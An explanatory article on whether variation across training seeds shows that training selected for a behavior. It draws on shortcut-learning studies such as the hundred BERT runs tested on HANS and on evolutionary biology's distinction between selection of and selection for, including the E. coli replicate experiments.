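# Using variation across random seeds to judge whether training selected for a behavior

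## Training runs, random seeds, and what it means to select for a behavior

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a computer makes while it trains a neural network. Two networks trained on the same data by the same procedure, differing only in their seeds, can score alike on test questions that resemble the training data and behave very differently on questions that do not. This variation may help show where a behavior comes from. If a trained model does something odd, training may have favored the odd behavior because it helped with the task, or the behavior may have come along with something else that helped. Retraining the model under new seeds and checking whether the behavior returns looks like a simple way to find out. Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a trait is an adaptation, and some of the vocabulary below comes from them.

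### What a run does and what a seed sets

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program typically starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong and small when they are right. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The training objective is the loss computed on the training data. In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, the objective is the reward, which training increases. A run is one complete training of a model from a given seed.

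A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In a typical image classifier's training run, the seed therefore determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In other setups, it can also change the training data. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained maze-running agents whose apparent preference for color over shape changed with the seed. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the mazes in which the agent trained, so the training data was only roughly the same across seeds.

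Researchers normally test a finished model on examples that they kept out of training. They split the data at random, so the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. This is called an in-distribution, or iid (independent and identically distributed), test. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data in some systematic way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could sort the pictures by shape, as a person would, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The held-out pictures had the same layout, so all three rules pass the in-distribution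 test, and more in-distribution testing would not show which one the network had learned. On pictures that broke the link between location and category, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned the location rule.

### Two rules with the same loss

A still simpler case will do for most of what follows. Every training picture shows either a red square, with the label A, or a blue circle, with the label B, in equal numbers. Shape predicts the label perfectly and so does color. There are four ways to complete a rule that gets both kinds of training picture right:

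| Rule | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: A if square | A | B | A | B |
| Color: A if red | A | B | B | A |
| Either: A if red or square | A | B | A | A |
| Both: A only if red and square | A | B | B | B |

Red squares and blue circles are all that the training data contain, and on these the four rules agree. They part ways on blue squares and red circles. The mathematics is short. Write $P$ for the distribution that the training examples come from and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The expected loss of a rule $f$ is then

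$$R_P(f)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(f(\text{red square}),A)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(f(\text{blue circle}),B).$$

This sum has no term for blue squares, so a rule can give any answer for them and still have zero loss. Testing on held-out pictures of the same two kinds doesn't distinguish these rules either, because the sum is the same.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the objective and on held-out data of the same kind. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where infinitely many answers solve the system and nothing in it determines which to choose. Underspecification also occurs in practical models. A hundred copies of the language model BERT that differed only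 in seed had similar results on held-out sentences, but their results varied widely on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail.

D'Amour and colleagues say that a training procedure sensitive only to in-distribution performance will return an arbitrary member of the set of good solutions, but those solutions need not be equally likely. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested something close to the toy case on real image networks. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colors and one of ten textures. In some versions of the dataset, shape and color matched perfectly, so either was enough to predict the label. After training, they froze the network and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal activations to measure how much information these carried about each feature. In AlexNet, an older image network, the classifier could recover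 color almost perfectly, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. In general, color was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which was also the order in the *untrained* networks.

So architecture and initial weights seem able to influence the outcome when the loss does not. However, Hermann and Lampinen fixed the weight initializations across experiments, so the bias toward color does not measure how much seeds differ. Information in the activations is also different from the answer the network would give for a blue square. Architecture can even rule out an outcome. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

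### Selection of and selection for

The question of whether training "selected for" the color rule borrows a phrase that the philosopher Elliott Sober defined precisely in the 1980s. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

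His illustration is a child's toy, which Luque (2016) describes in *From Toys to Games*. It has four platforms with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes and colors start on the top platform, and the smallest balls happen to be the green ones. When someone shakes the toy, only the small green balls reach the bottom. There was selection of green balls, since they got through, but the selection was for small size, since that is what let them through.

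In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that the distinction fails when two traits always occur together. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and if exactly the same animals in a population do both, they held, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that a claim about selection for a trait is an ordinary causal claim, which experiments can test. An experimenter could muffle the noise while the heart keeps pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the noise, and see how the animal fares. Geneticists do the same with two genes that always occur together when they knock out one, then the other, then both.

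The same reply applies to the red squares and blue circles. Color and shape coincide in the pictures, but a color rule and a shape rule are different mechanisms inside a network, and a researcher can test which one the network uses. If it uses the color rule, its loss jumps when the researcher turns every picture gray, but stays at zero when the researcher replaces every figure with a shapeless blob of the same color.

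Luque has a different complaint, that the toy makes selection look like a filter. He imagines ten birds on an island with plenty of food, two of which digest twice as fast as the others and so breed faster. Every bird survives and leaves young, so nothing is filtered out, yet there is plainly selection for fast digestion. The complaint is fair, and the filter picture fits training even worse, since a run reshapes a single network step by step and has no population to sort. But the definition doesn't involve filtering, and Luque keeps the distinction between "of" and "for" in his proposed replacement, a game in which balls copy themselves at different rates. For training, a reasonable translation is that there was selection for a feature of a network if having it improved the objective, and the weight updates strengthened it or kept it for that reason.

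Whether a trait improved the loss depends on what it is compared with. Sober's definition includes the comparison by requiring that the alternatives to the trait that are present in the population do worse. In the toy case, the color rule lowers the loss a great deal compared with guessing, but not at all compared with the shape rule. Someone who says that training selected for color is therefore right if they mean compared with guessing, and wrong if they mean compared with the shape rule.

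### Spandrels

The best-known illustration of a trait that nobody selected for is the spandrel, which Gould and Lewontin (1979) describe in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left where the rounded arches supporting a dome meet. In St. Mark's in Venice, each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water for one of the biblical rivers. The spaces result from the geometry of the dome and arches, and the mosaicists made use of them, but the design fits so well that a visitor could think the spaces exist to hold it.

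Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists kept making the visitor's mistake by confusing what a trait is good for now with why it arose, and by accepting stories about usefulness because they were plausible. In one of their examples, Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident male was out, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive toward the dummy and their own mates at first, and much less so later. Barash explained this as a defense against cuckoldry, which is a danger only until the eggs are laid. But the males may just have recognized the dummy. Barash did not test this by showing a male the dummy for the first time *after* egg-laying. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, they saw no such aggression toward mates, and they then offered a new adaptive story that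 covered both results.

Someone who finds an odd behavior in a trained model is in much the same position as Barash. They can nearly always think of some way the behavior might have helped during training.

### Required, reinforced, byproduct

The spandrels and Sober's question about the comparison suggest three categories of behavior. A behavior is *required* if it improved the training objective and every good solution that training can reach has it. A behavior is *reinforced* if it improved the objective in this run but a different behavior would have worked as well. Training selected for required behaviors in a strong sense and for reinforced behaviors in a weak sense. A *byproduct* is a behavior that did not itself improve the objective but came along with something that did, or with the architecture or the starting weights.

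In the toy case, answering A for a red square is required, since no rule without it reaches zero loss. Relying on at least one of color and shape is also required, because a network that ignored both would have no basis for its answers. D'Amour and colleagues give a less clear-cut example from medicine, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the best possible score on that data depends on using the ink, and every solution that reaches or comes close to that score will use it. The phrase "that training can reach" matters because some architecture might be able to represent color but not shape. Relying on color would then be required for networks of that design, even if other rules could in principle fit the data.

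In a run that ended with the color rule, training reinforced relying on color in particular. Color-sensitive weights lowered the loss, so the updates strengthened them, though shape-sensitive weights would have lowered it just as much.

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments give clear examples of byproducts of a network's starting point. They gave an untrained AlexNet pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A linear classifier could already recover either letter from one of the network's layers more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. After the network was trained to identify one of the two letters, a classifier recovered the other less accurately, but still above chance. The training task did not require this remaining information, which was left over from the random weights and the design of the network.

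### A rule and its verdicts

The remaining case is the answer for a blue square, which is the sort of behavior that people usually worry about. A network with the color rule answers B. Training did not select for that answer, because no blue square came up in training and so no answer for one ever raised or lowered the loss. Training did select for the color rule, at least weakly, and the out-of-distribution answer is a byproduct of that rule, just as the thumping of a heart is a byproduct of its pumping and did not itself help anyone survive.

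Training can reward a network for going by color without rewarding it for calling blue squares B. An observer who has seen only how the network labels the blue square will be tempted to say that training rewarded that particular answer.

The distinction is less clear when the unfamiliar input is rare in training instead of absent. Suppose one training picture in ten thousand shows a blue square labeled A. The color rule gets that picture wrong, for an error rate of 0.01 percent, so training slightly favors the shape rule. The definitions don't determine whether such weak pressure makes any difference in a run of ordinary length.

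Graying out the pictures shows what a finished network depends on, but not whether training had to produce that dependence. To investigate that, a researcher can rerun training from a new seed, which natural history seldom allows. Suppose ten runs with the same objective all reach zero loss on red squares and blue circles, but six of the finished networks answer B for a blue square and four answer A. Which of the three statuses does this disagreement rule out?

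## One hundred BERT models that agree in training and disagree on syntax

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran much the same experiment with a real language model, BERT, and a hundred runs instead of ten. They replaced the blue squares with sentences in which word order changes who did what to whom. The best and worst runs were about one percentage point apart on held-out sentences of the familiar kind, but scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent on one simple kind of unfamiliar sentence.

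### Entailment and three shortcuts

The task was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise *entails* the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis has to be true whenever the premise is. The training data came from MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs from several genres of English. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him," and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me." A third pair is neutral because someone who lives in Carrollton may or may not have a house there.

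A model can get many of these pairs right without much grammar. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, "entailment" is usually a good guess. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were making this guess, and they built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out. HANS targets three shortcuts:

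- The lexical overlap heuristic accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. It wrongly concludes from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.
- The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced," although it was the doctor who danced.
- The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

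The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. For each heuristic, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote five templates for pairs where it gives the right answer and five for pairs where it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd.

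HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50 percent. A model that strictly follows a heuristic scores 100 percent on the pairs where the heuristic gives the right label and 0 percent on the others. Crowdworkers, by contrast, did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, though they found HANS fairly hard and averaged 76 percent. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

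The BERT model in that first study behaved much as the heuristics predict. It was nearly perfect on most of the entailed pairs and usually far below chance on the non-entailed pairs, with 39 percent correct on one kind of sentence with "and" and 0 percent on pairs that only swapped subject and object. But those figures came from a single fine-tuned model, and a different seed might have given different results.

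### The hundred runs

BERT learns in two stages. In pretraining, it fills in missing words in a very large body of text and judges whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, it continues training on a specific task. McCoy, Min and Linzen took one pretrained BERT, added a small classifier that outputs the three MNLI labels, and fine-tuned the whole network for three epochs (passes through the training data). They did this a hundred times, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Because BERT's own weights started out the same every time, these runs had much more in common than runs trained from scratch would.

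On the MNLI development set, which was held out of training, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, any two runs agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels. Of the 9,815 pairs, all hundred runs got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. Some of the 526 arguably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is. In the premise of one of the 526, a man leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. Every run missed the contradiction, as a model relying on word overlap would.

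On HANS, the runs agreed closely wherever the heuristics give the right answer, with average scores of 96 to 99 percent. Where the heuristics fail, scores ranged from 1 to 14 percent on the subsequence pairs, from 3 to 24 percent on the constituent pairs, and from 5 to 55 percent on the lexical overlap pairs. Each of these categories combines five kinds of sentence, so the ranges leave out a good deal of detail. The table covers nine of the fifteen kinds on which a heuristic fails, and each score is the percentage of pairs that a run correctly labeled as non-entailment.

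| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
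| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
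| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the best-known result. The lowest score is only about one standard deviation below the mean, while the highest is nearly three above it, so most runs must have done badly and a minority much better. Even the best run got a third of the swaps wrong. All hundred models therefore relied on the shortcut, but to very different degrees. It would overstate the result to say that some models learned English grammar and others learned a shortcut.

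A run could also score well on the swaps by answering "non-entailment" more often on all kinds of pairs. This seems unlikely to explain much, because every run scored at least 93 percent on the entailed pairs with high word overlap.

On the passives, in the sixth row, all hundred runs by contrast scored between 0 and 4 percent. They also scored at least 99 percent on passives where the hypothesis does follow, such as inferring from "The authors were supported by the tourists" that the tourists supported the authors. So every run accepted a passive sentence as evidence that each party had helped or supported the other. Nothing in MNLI obviously requires this mistake, so close agreement between runs need not mean that training required the behavior.

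The same hundred runs varied widely on some constructions and almost not at all on others, so it makes little sense to ask how variable BERT is on syntax in general.

### What MNLI rewarded

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen searched the MNLI training set for pairs relevant to each heuristic. The counts for lexical overlap include those for subsequences, which include those for constituents.

| Heuristic | Training pairs that support it | Training pairs that contradict it |
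|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that answered "entailment" for every pair with complete word overlap would be right about 89 percent of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care." A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in every 3,000 training examples, to discourage the word-overlap heuristic.

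The overlap heuristic did better on the training objective than guessing, and only slightly worse than a real grasp of grammar. Getting all 261 exceptions wrong would lower training accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points, or by about 0.03 points if the model also used the negation shortcut. The loss can penalize a confident mistake more heavily than accuracy does, so the pressure during training may have been somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. The development set was no better for detecting the problem. If exceptions are as common there as in the training set, it contains six or seven of them, while changing the seed alone changed the number of pairs classified correctly by more than a hundred.

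This is close to the case of the rare blue squares. MNLI contained some evidence against the shortcut, but so little that a model could rely on the shortcut and still score as well as any other.

A further experiment by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suggests that BERT's architecture does not force it to rely on the heuristic. They added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data and trained BERT again. It then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score was 84.4 percent, compared with 84.1 percent before. BERT can therefore handle these constructions well and still get a good MNLI score, although this does not show that training on MNLI alone would ever produce this result.

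The added data did not always teach grammar, either. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added passive premises paired with false hypotheses but withheld those paired with true ones, BERT got none of the withheld pairs right. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails anything.

### Many equally good minima

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the spread reflects the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. A local minimum is a point on this surface where any small change in the weights raises the loss. They think MNLI training has many such minima that a network like BERT is equally likely to reach, so the initial weights and the order of examples can easily determine where a run ends up.

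The paper proposes two remedies. A model with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, would help to choose among the minima. Training data that cover more linguistic phenomena would leave fewer minima that ignore those phenomena. The paper also points out that children end up with similar grammars even though they hear very different sentences, whereas these networks learned different grammars from the same training data.

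The explanation fits the MNLI counts well, but it is still a conjecture, because the experiment measured only the models' answers and not the loss surface. Other researchers have since looked among these same models for basins, which are regions of weight space separated from one another by higher loss. The explanation is also incomplete, because runs settling arbitrarily into one of many minima doesn't explain why none of the hundred reached one that handles passives.

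### Earlier experiments on artificial tasks

Researchers had already seen this kind of spread in small networks, on tasks whose training data they had designed to fit more than one generalization. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from a set assigned to that symbol. The training sequences were 5 to 10 symbols long and never repeated a symbol. On new sequences of that kind, every network scored above 99 percent. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, scores ranged from 0.15 to 97.6 percent, with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 21.

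The network that did best on long sequences did worst of the 50 on sequences with repeated symbols, at 45.7 percent. Across the runs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.71. Ranking these seeds from good to bad generalizers would therefore be misleading, since a run could do well on one unfamiliar test and badly on another.

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) used far more runs. They trained networks on eight lookup tables, each mapping three-bit strings to three-bit strings, and on applying two tables in a row. For each combination of tables, they withheld two inputs for testing. A network that had learned to compose tables should handle these easily, but only 0.75 percent of 50,000 networks scored above 90 percent, and the average score was about 20 percent.

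Liška and colleagues then took the initial weights of one of their most successful networks and one of their least successful, and trained 1,000 more times from each. The two sets of results looked alike, so the initial weights had little effect, and the order of tasks and weight updates seems to have determined the outcome. This may not hold for other networks. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that initial weights and data order contributed about equally to differences in performance when pretrained models were fine-tuned on four standard language tasks.

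*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), a study of artificial syntax, found that one type of recurrent network got the first word right on the generalization test between 17 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the seed. The BERT experiment also found variation across seeds, but with a natural dataset that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

### Other models, other tests and other pretraining seeds

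Results from a hundred runs of one model on one test set might not hold for other models or test sets. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with only ten seeds each, but tested them on twelve sets of unusual inference problems. Some sets were about as stable as MNLI. Others, including HANS and a test of numerical reasoning, were unstable for nearly every model. RoBERTa, which is almost the same as BERT but had ten times as much pretraining data, still varied far more on HANS than on MNLI.

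The gap of only 4 points between the best and worst runs on HANS can be consistent with a range of 0 to 66, because Zhou and colleagues reported accuracy over the whole dataset. Nearly every run gets the same half of the pairs right, and the most variable category makes up only a sixth of the total, so a 50-point range in that category can shift the overall score by about eight points at most. Ten runs will also usually miss the extremes that appear in a hundred.

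Zhou and colleagues also explain why sets like HANS are so unstable. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a run gets item $i$ right and 0 if it does not, and let $A$ be its accuracy on $N$ items. The variance of $A$ across runs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j).$$

The first sum measures how much the answer to each item varies by itself, and it contributes little when there are many items. The second measures how much the answers to different items vary together. Zhou and colleagues found that the second contributes much more of the variance.

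If the answers to the 1,000 swap pairs in the BERT experiment varied independently around an average of 19 percent, the standard deviation of the score would be at most $\sqrt{0.19\times 0.81/1000}$, or about 1.2 points. The actual figure was 17 points, roughly what a test of five independent questions would give. Because the pairs come from one template, a run that changes its treatment of one will tend to change its treatment of many others. A wide spread on the swaps is therefore good evidence that the runs differ in some general tendency, but it is evidence of only one difference.

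Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS rose and fell sharply during training, while accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve. Some of the spread among finished models may therefore depend on when training happened to stop.

McCoy, Min and Linzen started every run from the same pretrained BERT, and they guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the spread. D'Amour and colleagues varied both stages. They pretrained a larger BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI twenty times, which produced a hundred models. These models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on ordinary MNLI questions. The rank correlation between these scores and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so choosing the run with the best MNLI score would be almost useless for finding one that does well on HANS.

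The pretraining seed did make a difference. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variance between the five pretrained copies with the variance among fine-tunings of the same copy, and report an F statistic of 4.95 for HANS and 25.11 for one test with spelling errors. With twenty fine-tunings per copy, pretraining accounts for roughly $(F-1)/(F-1+20)$ of the variance, which is about a sixth for HANS and over half for the spelling test. Five copies are too few for precise estimates, but someone who reran only the fine-tuning would miss some of the variation on HANS and probably most of it on the spelling test.

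The five pretrained copies also differed by 3.35 points on a benchmark of social stereotypes. That is more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. In a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, the copies differed in how strongly they linked occupations with gender, and this had almost no relation to their accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues ran similar tests on models for vision, medical imaging and health records, and found signs of underspecification in every case.

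### Later models on HANS

These experiments no longer reflect what language models can do. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS without fine-tuning them on MNLI. The models did poorly with no worked examples in the prompt and much better with one, and the gains leveled off at around ten. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and the best did well, though none fully solved HANS. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS sentences in the training data of two further models they had trained, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the results, at least for those two.

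A good score from one of these models does not show that training on MNLI no longer produces the shortcut. Madaan and colleagues gave the models a few examples in a prompt, whereas BERT was fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of pairs in which word overlap was a useful cue. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) is a closer comparison because it fine-tunes a Llama 2 model on MNLI and uses HANS to look for the same blind spot. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), a broader test of large language models, also takes 3,000 pairs per heuristic from HANS.

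There is now more direct evidence that the cue matters for BERT itself. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose shortcuts in MNLI and then edit sentences to remove a cue while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they concluded that it had relied on the cue. This is the same kind of test as turning the pictures gray. Their method rediscovered the overlap and negation shortcuts and confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa ignored cues for contradiction that BERT used, even though both were trained on MNLI.

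It is harder to say whether newer models still disagree from run to run. The Llama and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues compared are single releases, so we can't tell from their scores what another seed would have produced. The closest thing to a repeat of the older finding comes from the 70-billion-parameter model they trained for the study. They measured how steadily its scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means the score never fell. The result was 0.77 for MNLI and 0.57 for HANS, so performance on HANS was still less steady.

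## The argument from variation, in biology and in training

Someone who sees a hundred BERT models handle swapped subjects and objects so differently may conclude that training did not favor any particular way of handling them. Biologists have reasoned about traits in the same way for decades. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If selection favors a trait, replicates under the same conditions converge on it.
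2. These replicates did not converge on the trait.
3. Therefore, selection did not favor the trait.

In training, the replicates are runs with different seeds, and selection is the pressure of the training objective. The argument's first premise is that runs will converge on a trait if selection favors it, and its second is that the runs did not converge. The conclusion that selection did not favor the trait follows from these premises, so any fault must lie in one of them. The second can be checked by measurement. Whether the first is true depends on what "favors" means. If it means that the trait is required, the premise is true almost by definition, because every run that reaches a good solution will have the trait. If it means that the trait is reinforced, the premise is false, because another trait would have worked as well and some runs may have found that one instead. A failure to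 converge is therefore evidence that the trait was not required, which is a much weaker claim than that selection did not favor it.

People also reverse the argument and infer selection from convergence. This inference is invalid even if the first premise is true in both senses, because replicates can converge for other reasons.

Biologists have applied the argument to two kinds of replicate. Some compare populations that evolve separately under the same conditions, which fairly closely resembles rerunning training with new seeds. Others compare individuals within one population, which resembles it much less.

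### Thirty-six populations on maltose

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) compared whole populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. They took 12 genotypes from populations that had already adapted to glucose, started three new populations from each, and grew all 36 for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar. Then they measured each population's cell size and its fitness, meaning how fast it grew in competition with a standard strain.

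The design separates three influences. A change in the average of all 36 populations reflects adaptation. Differences between the groups descended from different founders reflect history, which here means whatever the 12 genotypes brought with them. Populations with the same founder started out identical and lived in identical conditions, so differences among them reflect chance, such as which mutations happened to arise first. If $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th measurement of the $j$-th population from founder $i$, then

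$$y_{ijk}=\mu+h_i+c_{ij}+e_{ijk},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $h_i$ is the effect of history, $c_{ij}$ is the effect of chance, and $e_{ijk}$ is measurement error.

To test whether chance had an effect, Travisano and colleagues compared the variation among populations with the same founder to the variation among repeated measurements of a single population. The ratio of the two, $F$, should be about 1 if chance has no effect. For fitness, $F$ was 1.20, and measurement error alone would produce a ratio at least that high 24 percent of the time ($P = 0.24$). Chance therefore had no significant effect on fitness, and the populations reached similar fitness whatever their history.

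Cell size is only weakly tied to fitness in these bacteria, and both chance and history still had large effects on it after 1,000 generations. As the argument from variation predicts, the populations converged in fitness, which selection favors by definition, but still differed in a trait that mattered less.

Travisano and colleagues also warned that a trait that changes in the same way in every population may still be a byproduct. It may be a correlated response, meaning that it changes because it is linked to another trait that selection favors.

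### Twelve populations on glucose

The maltose founders came from a longer experiment, which complicates the result. *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1995; first published in 1994) describes 12 populations that evolved on glucose for 10,000 generations. Each population grew from a single cell of the same strain, so the only genetic variation at the start was a neutral marker used to tell populations apart. Every day for 1,500 days, the experimenters moved one hundredth of each population to fresh medium, where it grew back a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. They also froze samples along the way so that they could later have evolved bacteria compete against their ancestor.

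All 12 populations became fitter and evolved larger cells. Both traits changed quickly for about 2,000 generations and then slowed almost to a stop. After 10,000 generations, average fitness had risen by 0.48 from the ancestor's value of 1, but the populations were not equally fit, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. Average cell size had increased by 0.44 femtoliters, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

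This is a serious problem for the first premise. If replicates can diverge even in fitness, no trait is favored strongly enough to guarantee convergence. The premise is more plausible as a claim about degree, because the spread in fitness was about 10 percent of the average gain, while the spread in cell size was about 30 percent.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a spread that is too small for one test to detect may still be real. Lenski and Travisano tested for differences in fitness at twenty time points, and only seven tests were significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence became strong when they combined all twenty. If they had tested at only one of those points, they would probably have found nothing significant, as happened in the maltose experiment.

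Lenski and Travisano concluded that the populations had probably reached different fitness peaks, meaning combinations of genes that no small change would improve. They thought it unlikely that the populations were approaching the same fitness at different speeds, because by generation 10,000 the rate of improvement had fallen from 0.108 per thousand generations early on to 0.008. The fitter populations also seemed to be improving faster than the others. A lack of mutations did not explain the differences, since they estimated that every possible single-letter change to the genome had occurred more than a hundred times in each population. But the order in which the mutations arose could have led populations toward different peaks.

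The bacteria kept getting fitter after the apparent plateau. *Self-Improvement Through the Ages* (Grens) reports that their fitness was still increasing after 50,000 generations, and *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) also describes continued gains. Some of the early differences between populations may therefore reflect different stages of a long rise in fitness. Differences between training runs may likewise reflect different stages of improvement if the runs are stopped while the loss is still falling slowly.

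### A consistent change that was probably not the target

Cell size in the glucose experiment illustrates the correlated response that Travisano and colleagues warned about. It increased in all 12 populations, and within each population it rose with fitness. Someone looking only at these trends would probably conclude that selection favored large cells.

Lenski and Travisano checked this by comparing two slopes. Within a population over time, fitness rose by an average of 1.063 per femtoliter of cell volume. If selection favored large cells themselves, and size and fitness were rigidly linked, then populations with larger cells should also be fitter at any given moment, with about the same slope. The average slope between populations was only 0.187, which was not significantly different from zero. The link between size and fitness had weakened as the populations diverged, so selection was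 probably targeting other traits.

Researchers can apply the same check to training runs. If a behavior appears in every run but the runs with more of it do no better on the training objective, the behavior may only accompany something else that does help. The check needs some variation between runs, and it cannot prove that a trait was useless. Lenski and Travisano would have preferred to change cell size directly while holding everything else constant, but genes usually affect several traits at once. Researchers can more easily change one feature of a network's input, as with the grayed-out pictures.

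### Rare but favored, and similar but different elsewhere

A more striking exception to the first premise comes from later in the glucose experiment. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, while none of the other 11 had done so after more than 65,000 generations (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*). The flasks contain citrate, so this ability gave the bacteria a second source of food, which was plainly an advantage. Yet a biologist who relied on the argument from variation would conclude that selection did not favor it.

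When the experimenters restarted evolution from frozen samples, they found that the ability depended on particular earlier mutations. It was rare because it was hard to evolve. A training run may likewise miss a useful behavior that another run finds, even when no alternative is as good.

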